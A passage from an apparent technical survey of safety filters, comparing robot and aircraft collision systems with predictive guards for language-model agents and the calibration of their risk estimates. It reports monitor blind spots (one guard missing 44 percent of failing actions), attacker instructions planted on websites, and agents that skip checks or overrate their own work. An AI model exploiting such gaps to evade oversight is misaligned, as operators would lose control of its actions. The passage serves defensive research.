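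The robot scans its surroundings with lasers and divides the map into squares. For each square, it estimates several dangers, including collision, tipping over, slipping and falling into a hole. It combines them into one score with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The score is more uncertain where the robot has seen little. Assuming that the dangers are independent and follow bell curves, the CVaR of the score is

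CVaR = μ + σ φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / (1 − α)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ⁻¹ is the function used earlier for safety margins. In this formula α is the share of outcomes left out of the average, so α = 0.9 gives the average of the worst 10 percent.

Suppose the robot can cross either rubble that it has seen clearly, with a mean score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, or a dark patch of floor that looks smoother, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. At α = 0.5, the CVaR is 0.54 for the rubble and 0.46 for the floor, so the robot chooses the floor. At α = 0.9, the CVaR is 0.59 for the rubble and 0.65 for the floor, so it chooses the rubble. Dixit and colleagues value being able to make the whole system bolder or more cautious by changing one number.

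STEP plans in two stages because solving the full problem over a long distance would take too long. It first searches the map for a low-risk route to the goal, using only positions. This search also relies on a worst-case bound, rating each position at least as dangerous as the worst speed or orientation the robot could have there. A model predictive controller then plans a shorter, more detailed path that follows the route, keeps the CVaR below a maximum and respects the robot's physical limits.

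If the controller finds no acceptable plan, the robot takes the best-scoring collision-free path from a stored library. If every stored path leads to a collision, it brakes as hard as it can. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may still hit something, but they hope the impact will have little energy. When the robot is trapped, STEP can also gradually lower α until it finds a way out.

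Lowering α makes sense for a robot that would otherwise stay stuck in a cave. For an agent, it would make the filter more permissive whenever a task ran into difficulty, which an attacker could exploit. Operators also can't work out from the CVaR limit how often the robot will fail. The limit applies to a score whose weights the designers chose, and a score of 0.6 does not correspond to any particular number of falls per kilometre.

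### Fighter jets and laboratory tests

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014, is close to the simplest form of safety filter. It protects pilots who have passed out or lost track of the ground. The system continually predicts the path of one recovery manoeuvre, rolling level and pulling up hard, and compares that path with a stored terrain map plus a safety margin. It takes control only when the aircraft is about to lose its last chance to recover this way, and returns control afterwards. The system has saved more than ten pilots.

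The designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way above preventing crashes. Pilots would have disliked a system that interrupted normal low flying and might have switched it off. Auto GCAS can intervene late because its fallback is fast and well tested. An agent's filter could intervene equally late for edits to a file with a reliable backup, but it would have to act before the agent made a payment or sent an email.

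In the laboratory, researchers at ETH Zurich used a predictive safety filter on a miniature remote-controlled race car to keep it on the track whether a human or a learned controller was driving. Other groups have tested safety filters and chance-constrained collision avoidance on small quadrotors. These experiments show that the calculations can run fast enough on real machines, but short runs in a controlled room reveal little about rare failures. The p-Sulu Planner's flights and Han and colleagues' underwater vehicle had explicit limits on total risk, but both were only simulated.

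### Why builders choose worst-case bounds

These examples support the hypothesis that fielded systems tend to use worst-case bounds and simple fallbacks rather than joint chance constraints, though three systems are a small sample. STEP is a partial exception because it uses a probabilistic measure of risk, but its last resort is still to brake.

Perseverance's designers knew about chance constraints, since Masahiro Ono, who co-wrote the papers on Iterative Risk Allocation and the p-Sulu Planner, also helped develop ENav and ACE. Otsu, Ono and their co-authors explain that spacecraft software has to be conservative because nobody can go to Mars to repair a rover. They accept that ACE will sometimes reject a safe path, but consider it unacceptable to approve an unsafe one. They also needed a check that was fast and always took the same time, which ruled out an exact calculation.

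A bound based on the highest rock and the length of the suspension arms has another advantage, which they do not mention. It avoids assuming an error distribution. When the acceptable risk is close to zero, the margin for a chance constraint depends heavily on that assumption, as the earlier comparison of safety margins showed. Engineers still have to judge how large the camera errors can be.

Dixit and colleagues had different priorities because their robots had to cross ground they could barely see, and a strict worst-case rule would probably have left the robots with nowhere to go. They also justify relaxing the risk limit during a run on practical grounds, since it is hard to guarantee that this kind of nonlinear problem will always have a solution.

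Otsu and colleagues mention that a probabilistic version of ACE could be less cautious, and the two months without AutoNav are a reason the team might want one.

For AI agents, a worst-case bound is easiest to find inside a sandbox. If a script can write to only one folder and has no network connection, the filter can list everything the script might damage without predicting what it will do. An agent with access to a company's email could send confidential data to anyone, and a filter based on that worst case would block every message. To allow any messages, the filter would need either limits on the agent's permissions, such as a fixed list of recipients, or a credible estimate of how likely the harm is.

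## What has been built for language-model agents, and how well does it work?

Researchers have built several guards that look ahead before a language-model agent's action runs, and each reduced failures in its designers' own tests. None has all the parts of the control engineers' template. Of the four guards described here, only one calculates a probability of failure, and none tracks the risk already taken. When a separate team added forecasts to four recent models, the safety gains were mixed, and the strictest version used about three to six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes).

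### From text to a control problem

A language-model agent's filter has only text and records of tool calls to work with, unlike a car's filter, which uses positions, speeds and braking forces. Its designers must therefore choose what will serve as the state, the model, the limit and the fallback.

Pandya and colleagues make these choices most explicitly, in their ReGuard system. They distinguish the true state of the world, such as the money in a user's account, from what the agent observes, such as the text of a web page. The agent never has access to the true state, so the filter works from an encoded summary of recent observations and actions. They also distinguish the agent's words from the effect those words have. For example, "steer left" changes nothing until software turns it into a steering command, and it is only advice if a person is driving.

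Their limit is a failure margin, a number that is positive while the world is safe and negative after a failure. For a shopping agent with a $50 budget, it is

margin = 50 − cart total

so a $42 cart has a margin of 8 and a $57 cart has a margin of −7. The margin measures outcomes, so nobody has to define how far apart two mouse clicks are. But it works best when the outcome comes in amounts, as money does, and a leak of customer records is closer to a yes-or-no event.

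*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), originally called Pro2Guard, describes the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts and counts how often past runs moved from one combination of these facts to another. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model the contents of the screen and a list of written policies, and prompts it to predict what the proposed action would lead to.

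| | ReGuard | ProbGuard | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Encoded text of recent observations and actions | A few yes-or-no facts | The screen, the current plan and the last seven steps |
| Model | A simulator, used only in training | Frequencies from past runs | A language model's forecast |
| Limit | The margin must stay positive | The chance of staying safe must exceed a threshold | Written policies |
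| When the check fails | A learned recovery action | Stop the agent or warn it | Ask the agent for another action |

The car filter changes the proposed action as little as possible, which requires a way to measure the distance between actions. All three systems drop this objective. ReGuard substitutes its own action, while ProbGuard and SafePred can let the agent decide what to change.

### ReGuard's test for a way out

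ReGuard rates each situation by how close the world would come to failure if the agent did everything it could to avoid it:

V(z) = max over policies of [min over t ≥ 0 of margin(s_t)]

Here z is the encoded summary, s_t is the true state at step t, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. If the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle, a value of 0.3 metres means that the best available path misses everything by at least 30 cm. A negative value means that no choice of actions can prevent a crash. A proposed action a then gets the score

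Q(z, a) = min(margin after the action, average value of the next situation)

ReGuard passes the proposed action if that action's score is positive and otherwise takes the action with the highest score. Similarly, Wabersich and colleagues' filter passes an action only if a backup can keep the next state safe. Their filter computes a backup plan at every step, whereas ReGuard learns the scores in advance and has no plan to inspect.

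Pandya and colleagues used trial and error in a simulator to train a one-billion-parameter language model to produce these scores. Training on a safety score alone would probably have produced gibberish, so they restricted the model's output to words to which the original model assigned high probability. Training took 66 hours on one graphics card for a driving task and 150 hours for a shopping task.

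Because the formula uses an average, an action can pass despite a serious risk of failure. Suppose an action leads to a value of 10 with 90 percent probability and −20 with 10 percent probability. The average is 7, so the action passes, although it fails one time in ten. A designer could avoid this by scoring every safe outcome as 1 and every failure as −1. The average would then be 1 − 2p, where p is the probability of failure, and limiting p to 1 percent would require an average of at least 0.98. Pandya and colleagues used distances and dollars, which have the advantage of changing gradually before a failure.

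In the driving test, a simulated car moved at constant speed past two round obstacles. At each step, the model read a description of the car's surroundings and chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. The table gives the results when each method steered the car by itself. Two of the methods learned from labels on single actions rather than from later outcomes.

| Method | Reached the goal | Failed |
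|---|---|---|
| Filter given the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Single-action labels from that filter | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Single-action labels from a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

ReGuard came within eight percentage points of a filter that had the exact positions, although it worked from text. Single-action labels were enough when they came from a filter that already accounted for each action's consequences, but few agent tasks have such a filter. The GPT-5 result is a poor guide to current models because they are newer and an operator could let them reason for longer.

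ReGuard's monitor passed 99 percent of the actions from which its recovery policy could keep the car safe, but it caught only 56 percent of those from which the recovery policy would fail. It let the other 44 percent through because it overestimated the recovery policy's ability to keep the car safe. Conventional filters usually err toward excess caution instead.

The shopping test was much smaller, with only eight starting carts. The agent had to get an overfull cart below $50 before checkout, with a limited number of changes. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven carts, while the one-billion-parameter model without the safety training succeeded with five. Seven successes out of eight give a 95 percent confidence interval of 47 to almost 100 percent for the true success rate.

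### Stopping compared with recovering

Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard to protect three language models of different sizes while the models drove the car. For comparison, they trained a classifier modelled on LlamaGuard, a guard model from Meta, to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. When the classifier predicted a crash, it blocked the action and the simulation ended.

This gave the lowest failure rate, but the car reached the goal no more often than without a guard. The low failure rate also depended on the rules of the simulation, since a real car keeps moving when its software refuses to steer. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models, although it was trained with only the smallest.

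Giving the classifier a good fallback hardly helped. One of the recovery policies that Pandya and colleagues paired with it had reached the goal 81.9 percent of the time when the policy steered the car throughout. But the classifier predicted only one step ahead, and the car often had no room left to turn away by the time it predicted a crash. An agent's guard would have the same problem if it relied on restoring a backup but raised the alarm only after the agent had deleted that backup. Designers need to develop the alarm and the fallback together so that the alarm comes while the fallback still works.

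In a third test, the filter could only advise a driver, played by another language model. It raised the success rate from 44.9 to 64.2 percent with an ordinary driver, and from 26.4 to 41.6 percent with one who followed only advice that sounded urgent. The second driver still failed in 57.1 percent of runs, even though the experimenters had told the filter which way to steer and it only had to phrase the advice persuasively. A filter that refers problems to a person also depends on whether that person acts on its warning.

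Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that training requires a simulator that reliably labels outcomes as safe or unsafe, and that each trained filter enforces one fixed set of limits. A shopping site is fairly easy to simulate, but a company's mail system is harder because the simulation would have to include what recipients do with the messages.

### ProbGuard's Markov chain

Like Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor, ProbGuard assigns a probability of failure to each of a few states. In one household task, the agent must not stay out of the kitchen too long while the stove is on. Each state specifies whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Wang and colleagues treat the task as a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

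They estimate these probabilities from recorded runs. In their example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 cases in which it was in the kitchen with the stove off, or about 17 percent. Some possible moves may never occur in the recordings, so the method adds one to the count of every move that makes physical sense:

P(j | i) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)

Here n_ij is the number of recorded moves from state i to state j, n_i is the total number of recorded moves out of i, and k_i is the number of possible moves out of i.

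The monitor uses the chain to calculate the probability of ever reaching the unsafe state. Suppose an agent in the kitchen with the stove on has a 60 percent chance of finishing safely and a 40 percent chance of leaving. Once outside, it has a 75 percent chance of returning in time and a 25 percent chance of staying away too long. If p is the probability of eventual failure from the kitchen and q is the probability from outside, then

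p = 0.4q

q = 0.75p + 0.25

which gives p ≈ 0.14 and q ≈ 0.36. These probabilities cover the rest of the task, so there is no horizon to truncate. The monitor intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ. With θ = 0.7, it would intervene when the agent left the kitchen. With θ = 0.9, it would intervene as soon as the stove was on, which happens whenever the agent cooks.

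ReGuard's score depends on the best the agent could do from its current situation, whereas ProbGuard's probability depends on what the agent usually does. ProbGuard therefore assigns a high risk to an agent that often forgets to turn off the stove, even if a single command would do it. ProbGuard's published algorithm also evaluates the agent's current state rather than its proposed action, so a payment to the wrong account could go out before the calculated risk changed.

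Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its instructions. The warning included the relevant rule, the current state and the evidence for the prediction. The last two columns compare each version with the unmonitored agent.

| Response | θ | Unsafe | Completed | Unsafe outcomes avoided | Completed tasks lost |
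|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% | – | – |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 28% | 18% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 47% | 31% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 87% | 66% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 65% | 20% |

Stopping at θ = 0.9 avoided nearly all the unsafe outcomes, but mainly by ending most tasks, good and bad. The warning was a much better compromise, avoiding almost two-thirds of the unsafe outcomes while losing only a fifth of the completed tasks. However, the warning is only text, so the agent can ignore it.

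Stopping the agent does have one mathematical advantage over warning it. The calculated risk covers the whole remaining task, and a safe stop can only reduce it. If the chain is accurate, a monitor that stops the agent at θ = 0.9 keeps the risk of the entire task below 10 percent. With stopping, 2.6 percent of tasks ended unsafely, which is consistent with this limit. A warning changes how the agent behaves, so the chain no longer describes it and the limit no longer holds. With warnings, 14.1 percent of tasks ended unsafely.

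A 1 percent limit would be impractical with this agent. Without a monitor, it failed in about 40 percent of tasks, so the calculated risk would often exceed 1 percent from the start. The calculation assumes that nobody will correct the agent later, the same assumption that made the margins so wide in planners without feedback.

Wang and colleagues also tested the method on Apollo, self-driving software that does not use a language model. They measured how early the monitor warned of violations in seven scenarios and how often it raised false alarms in safe ones.

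| θ | Warning time | False alarms in safe scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning, almost 39 seconds, is not very useful because the monitor also gave false alarms in every safe scenario at that threshold. The only threshold without false alarms allowed a calculated risk of up to 70 percent, and at that threshold three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation.

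Each chain came from only 30 recorded runs. Wang and colleagues calculate that estimating the risk to within 10 percentage points at 95 percent confidence would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks. Even an error of 10 points would be far too large for a filter with a 1 percent limit. The monitor is fast, though, taking less than 50 milliseconds per check in the household tasks once it has stored the probability for each state.

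### SafePred's written forecasts

SafePred is for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its designers give the example of an agent that upgrades the computer's main Python installation to get a project running. The upgrade solves the immediate problem but breaks system tools that depend on the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the whole system. SafePred tries to predict such consequences as follows:

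1. Give a language model the task, the plan, the screen, the recent steps, the policies and the proposed action.
2. Have it describe the immediate change to the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, such as an obstacle that nobody can undo.
3. Have it list the policies that the action would violate, and convert the list into a risk score with a fixed rule.
4. Run the action if the score is no higher than a threshold.
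5. Otherwise, give the agent an explanation, have it revise its plan and propose another action, and check again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

The long-term forecast is a general description rather than a sequence of predicted screens. Chen and colleagues argue that errors build up when a model predicts one screen after another, and that an attacker could change the environment at any point. The risk score is not a probability. The published algorithm does not specify what happens when the attempts run out, which is when a control engineer would want a fallback.

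The experiments tested a GPT-4o-based agent on two benchmarks. OS-Harm tests for misbehaviour on a desktop computer, and WASP tests whether instructions an attacker planted on a website can mislead the agent. HarmonyGuard, an earlier system, checks actions against written policies and suggests corrections, but makes no forecasts.

| Guard | OS-Harm, followed policies | OS-Harm, completed task | WASP, followed policies | WASP, completed task |
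|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred had the best results on both benchmarks. On WASP, however, HarmonyGuard achieved most of SafePred's improvement in policy compliance without forecasting. SafePred had a larger advantage there in task completion, and its revised plans may account for much of that.

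SafePred is mainly meant to address long-term risks, but the evidence on how well it does so is limited. The unguarded agent already followed the policies in 93.2 percent of the OS-Harm tasks with such risks, which left little room for improvement. The reported completion rates also contain an error. They are 35.0 percent for tasks with long-term risks, 42.9 percent for tasks with short-term risks and 35.0 percent for all tasks together, but an overall average cannot equal the lower of its two parts.

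Chen and colleagues had the guards label individual steps in recorded WASP runs. SafePred labeled 90.6 percent of the steps correctly, and HarmonyGuard 89.5 percent. SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of the safe steps. At that rate, it would wrongly block 13 or 14 actions in a task with 300 harmless ones, although it would first ask the agent for another proposal rather than interrupt a person.

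### A faster forecast

SafePred did much worse when *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Dhodapkar and Pishori's simulated tasks. It detected 37.0 percent of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 44.4 percent of the safe ones. Each check took 7.7 seconds, so checking 300 actions would take 38 minutes.

DreamGuard replaces the language model's written forecasts with a small recurrent network. The network carries a fixed-size summary from one step to the next, so the computation per step does not grow as the run gets longer. It predicts how the proposed action would change that summary, then scores both the immediate danger and the danger that builds up over several steps.

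On the same tasks, DreamGuard detected 96.3 percent of the unsafe runs, wrongly flagged 3.7 percent of the safe ones and took 27 milliseconds per check. Its first alarm came an average of 3.6 steps before the first harmful action. DreamGuard had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained and calibrated on other runs from the same benchmark. With the same thresholds on three other benchmarks, it detected 74 to 77 percent of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 10 to 29 percent of safe ones.

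Lin and colleagues chose DreamGuard's thresholds using the highest score in each of a set of safe runs, aiming to limit how many runs have a false alarm rather than how many actions do. This suits agents well, since false alarms add up over a long task. But DreamGuard can only hold or block an action, not propose a safer one.

### What the forecasts add

The tests of SafePred leave open whether better forecasts caused the improvement, because the system also rejects actions, explains the policies and makes the agent replan. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, separated some of these effects by running agents with three levels of forecasting:

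- No forecast: the agent acted on its own judgement.
- Optional: the agent could request a forecast for an action and decide what to do with it.
- Enforced: a gate modelled on SafePred checked actions before they ran, blocked those with too high a predicted risk and asked the agent for a revised proposal.

In the main experiments, the same model was both the agent and the forecaster. The table shows the results on HarnessAudit, a benchmark of office-style workflows. The safety score measures how well the agent respected limits on tools, files and the flow of information. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and partly completed tasks earn partial credit.

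| Model | Safety: none | Safety: optional | Safety: enforced | Completion: none | Completion: optional | Completion: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

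Optional forecasts raised the safety score for two models and lowered it for the other two. Enforced forecasts raised the score for all four, by 3 to 10 points, but completion fell noticeably for GLM and GPT. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since three separate baselines for the same Qwen agent ranged from 76.8 to 78.8.

The gate helped less in simulated household tasks. The share of tasks confirmed both successful and safe rose from 20 to 33 percent for Gemini, but it fell slightly for Qwen and GPT and fell from 28 to 21 percent for GLM. The evidence that an enforced check helps is therefore fairly consistent for office work but weak for household tasks.

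The trade-off remained when a different model made the forecasts. With Gemini or DeepSeek as the forecaster, the Qwen agent's safety score fell by about 5 or 6 points when the forecasts were optional and rose by about 3 or 4 when they were enforced. Enforcement slightly reduced completion with either forecaster.

The gate also raised average token use per office task from about 135,000 without forecasts to 850,000, a factor of 6.31. For household tasks, average use rose from 45,000 to 141,000, a factor of 3.15. Each rejected action leads to another proposal and another forecast, and the models have to process the policies and the history again each time.

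Agents made poor use of the optional forecasts. In the office tasks, they requested a forecast in 25 to 47 percent of runs, depending on the model. They changed their next action after about 90 percent of requests, but the recorded rate of changing an unsafe action to a safe one was only 0 to 20 percent.

### Weaker warnings further ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately, using seven models and recorded runs. The forecaster received the history and a proposed action, then predicted whether that action or a particular later one would violate a rule. The furthest prediction was for the sixth action in office tasks and the third in household tasks.

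Overall accuracy was misleading because most actions were harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that calls every action safe is 95 percent accurate but detects none of the risky ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured recall, the share of risky actions that the model detects. For several models, recall fell sharply after the first action while accuracy stayed about the same. Recall did not always fall, and in a few household results it recovered at later steps. Giving the forecaster the full rules for the task could improve recall.

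This test is harder in one respect than a safety filter's task. A forecaster that correctly assesses the danger of the proposed action could still miss a violation four actions later because it mispredicted what the agent would do next. A filter only has to establish that a safe fallback will still exist after the next action, which may be easier if the fallback is simple and well tested.

### Safety scores with corrupted forecasts

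If the content of the forecasts made the agents safer, damaging it should remove the benefit. Zhao and colleagues damaged the forecasts in five ways for the Qwen agent in the office tasks. They also replaced the forecasts with the result of running the proposed action in a sandboxed copy of the environment.

| Feedback to the agent and the gate | Safety score | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 |
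| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated explanation, same risk judgement | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed risk judgement | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result from the sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The safety score rose when the explanation was unrelated to the action, and rose further when the forecast was the opposite of the model's prediction. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a better safety score does not prove that an agent used the forecast.

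The test with an unrelated explanation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the gate still received the original judgement of whether the action was risky and could block the same actions. The agent lost only the explanation that would have helped it find an alternative, and the drop in completion suggests that this explanation was useful. Three of the other kinds of damage also left the risk judgement unchanged.

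Only the reversed forecast changed what the gate allowed. Most actions are harmless, so the reversed gate presumably blocked most of the work. An agent that does very little breaks few rules, which would explain why the highest safety score came with a completion score of 13.7. Designers should therefore compare any guard with one that blocks actions at random at the same rate.

The sandbox result is more troubling for predictive filters. The sandbox gave the gate the real outcome of the next action, as far as the safety checks could detect it, yet the safety score was no better than with an ordinary forecast. Zhao and colleagues point out that checking one action does not prevent violations later in the run. In control terms, the gate had an almost perfect model but a horizon of one step and no terminal safe set, so it could approve an action that was harmless itself but left the agent without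 a safe way to continue.

Recorded reasoning from individual runs shows how a forecast can also make an agent less careful. In one office task, the agent treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and published a document without checking further. In a household task, the agent tried a suggested precaution that was impossible, then carried on pouring water as originally planned. A filter that tested its fallback before approving the action could have prevented the second failure.

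### Which parts of the template exist

Of the four guards, ReGuard comes closest to guaranteeing that a permitted action will exist at the next step. If its scores were exact and the environment had no randomness, every situation with a positive value would have an action leading to another situation with a positive value. But the trained model only approximates the scores, and it missed 44 percent of the actions after which its fallback would fail.

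*Lookahead-R* (Wu, Guo and Li, 2026) helps an agent choose among thousands of tools within a time limit. Its planner keeps a running budget of the time left. It predicts how long each call would take, deducts that time and rejects options that would exceed the budget. A filter could budget risk in the same way, but it would need a credible probability of harm for each call.

The table compares the guards with Wabersich and colleagues' filter for physical systems.

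| System | Multi-step forecast | Explicit probability | Task-wide risk budget | Fallback | Feasibility guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wabersich and colleagues' filter | Yes, with a terminal safe set | Yes, for each step | No | Stored backup plan | Yes, under its assumptions |
| ReGuard | Yes, within the learned score | No | No | Learned recovery policy | Only if the scores were exact |
| ProbGuard | Yes, to the end of the task | Yes | No running account, but stopping limits the total if the chain is accurate | Stop or warn | No |
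| SafePred | A general description of later effects | No | No | Ask the agent for another action | No |
| DreamGuard | A score for danger in the coming steps | No | No | Hold or block | No |

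## Can the estimated probabilities be trusted?

The estimated probabilities usually can't be trusted yet for the rare failures that matter most. A chance constraint limits the estimated risk, so it protects the operator only if the real risk is no higher than the estimate. Language models now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters, but their estimates for events with odds of 1 in 1,000 or less remain largely untested. Testing such estimates directly takes thousands of failure-free trials. Statistical methods can replace some of that testing, but they rely on assumptions that often don't hold for AI agents.

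### What calibration does and doesn't guarantee

Engineers can often measure the errors that a robot's filter must allow for, as Perseverance's engineers did with camera errors. Even then, a guarantee can depend on an assumption about the model. Wabersich and colleagues, for example, assume that the model's error stays within a known set. An agent's filter has to estimate the chance that a script follows a link out of its folder, or that a supplier's bank details have changed. These events are rare and have different causes, so there is no single noise distribution to measure.

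A forecaster is calibrated if the events it rates at 10 percent happen about 10 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error, which groups similar forecasts and averages the gap between forecast and observed frequency. A filter also needs the forecaster to discriminate, which means giving harmful actions higher probabilities of harm than harmless ones. If 1 in 1,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, a forecaster that rates every action at 0.1 percent is perfectly calibrated, but a filter with a 1 percent limit would approve all of them.

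Calibration also holds only on average. Suppose a filter rates 1,000 payments at 0.5 percent risk each. The real risk is 0.1 percent for 900 of them and 4.1 percent for the other 100, which go to new suppliers. The average is 0.5 percent, so the ratings are calibrated, but an agent that pays only new suppliers runs about eight times the rated risk.

This is a problem for a running risk budget, as Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *CASEL*. Their simulated filter decides whether to run each tool call directly, verify it, try it in a sandbox or ask a person. An optional ledger adds up the expected harm of the calls that run directly and blocks further ones when the budget is used up. The proof that the ledger limits total harm requires every entry to be at least as high as the true expected harm, which a calibrated estimate doesn't ensure.

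With the same amount of computing, the ledger raised the share of simulated tasks with a seriously harmful failure from 7.0 to 11.8 percent. Once the ledger was full, the filter used its checks on low-risk calls late in the task. The simulation relied on assumptions about how well each kind of check works, so real results could differ. A budget may still be useful as a hard stop, but this one was a poor guide to where checks help most.

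### What it costs to test for rare failures

Suppose an operator tests n independent actions and none causes harm. If the real failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

So 300 trials without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 such trials. If one trial fails, the 300,000 rises to about 474,000. For a task of 500 calls with a total risk of 1 percent, the earlier even split allowed a risk of 1 in 50,000 per call, which would take 150,000 trials without a failure to confirm.

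The trials must also be independent and match real use. Calls from the same task aren't independent, so Zhang and colleagues kept only one randomly chosen call from each task when they calibrated their filter's approval threshold. At 15 minutes per task, 300,000 tasks would take 75,000 hours of running time. An operator could run many at once, but would still need 300,000 realistic tasks and a reliable way to tell which ones ended in harm. A new version of the agent's model could make the results obsolete.

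Methods that allow for some failures can need far more data. Zhang and colleagues' threshold rule adds the following margin to the average harm observed in n records:

√(ln(K/β)/(2n))

K is the number of thresholds considered, and β is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. With 40,000 simulated tasks, K = 20 and β = 0.1, the margin was about 0.010 on a harm scale from 0 to 1. The lowest limit tested that the rule could certify was 0.014, although the true average harm there was only 0.0035. Shrinking the margin to 0.00001 would take about 26 billion records.

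Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) creates a deliberately unsafe version of a model, samples its answers, and weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If half of the unsafe model's answers are harmful and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original, the estimated risk is 1 in 10,000. The method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

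*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates even smaller probabilities, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, by splitting the event into stages. A chance of 1 in a million could become three successive chances of 1 in 100, each large enough to estimate by sampling.

Both methods estimate how likely a model is to produce certain text, but a filter also has to predict what a command will do to a particular file system. The text estimates don't transfer well either. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

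### How well language models estimate risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records). The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies partly on extrapolation. The questions come from prediction markets and public data such as economic statistics.

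Such results reveal little about very small risks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) checked forecasts of 1,367 events, about three-quarters of them in sports, and found that all the selected models were better calibrated than the market. But its lowest probability group covers 0 to 10 percent, so a model's score would hardly change if it gave a probability of 1 in 10,000 to events that happen 1 time in 100. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) warns more generally that forecasts can pass standard calibration checks and still be unreliable for extreme events.

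Models have also been too optimistic about agents' work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of each model then reviewed the finished code and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
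| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The reviewers could barely tell good code from bad. Given one successful attempt and one failed attempt, they would have picked the successful one 51 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Estimates made before the work started did slightly better, at 53 to 64 percent, though the difference may be due to chance.

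For GPT, a simple statistical correction based on past results cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. The correction lowered the estimates but didn't make them better at distinguishing successes from failures. Newer models may judge agents' work better, and failing a programming task is not the same as causing harm. But a filter that overestimated safety to the same degree would approve too many actions.

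Training can help. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small model state its confidence c at every step and rewarded it according to the outcome Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

The model's average reward is highest when it states the true probability. In simulated household tasks, this kind of training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, but still had difficulty telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. A filter has more need of this second ability, because it must distinguish a dangerous action from a safe way of doing the same job.

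This reward also does little to make probability estimates accurate for rare events. If the true chance of failure is 1 in 1,000, a model that outputs zero loses an average of only one-millionth of a point compared with one that outputs the true chance.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard model that reasons before it answers and found that 99.8 percent of its scores were at zero or one. An operator who tightened the limit from 1 to 0.1 percent would therefore see almost no change in what such a guard allowed. A guard that gave only a label had a calibration error of 4.3 percent, or 1.5 percent after a simple correction.

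An accurate classifier isn't necessarily well calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), two of the most accurate guards gave less reliable confidence scores than a guard built on a different method. *UniGuard* (2026) found that an uncalibrated guard's confidence varied between interfaces, so a threshold tuned on conversations may not suit tool calls.

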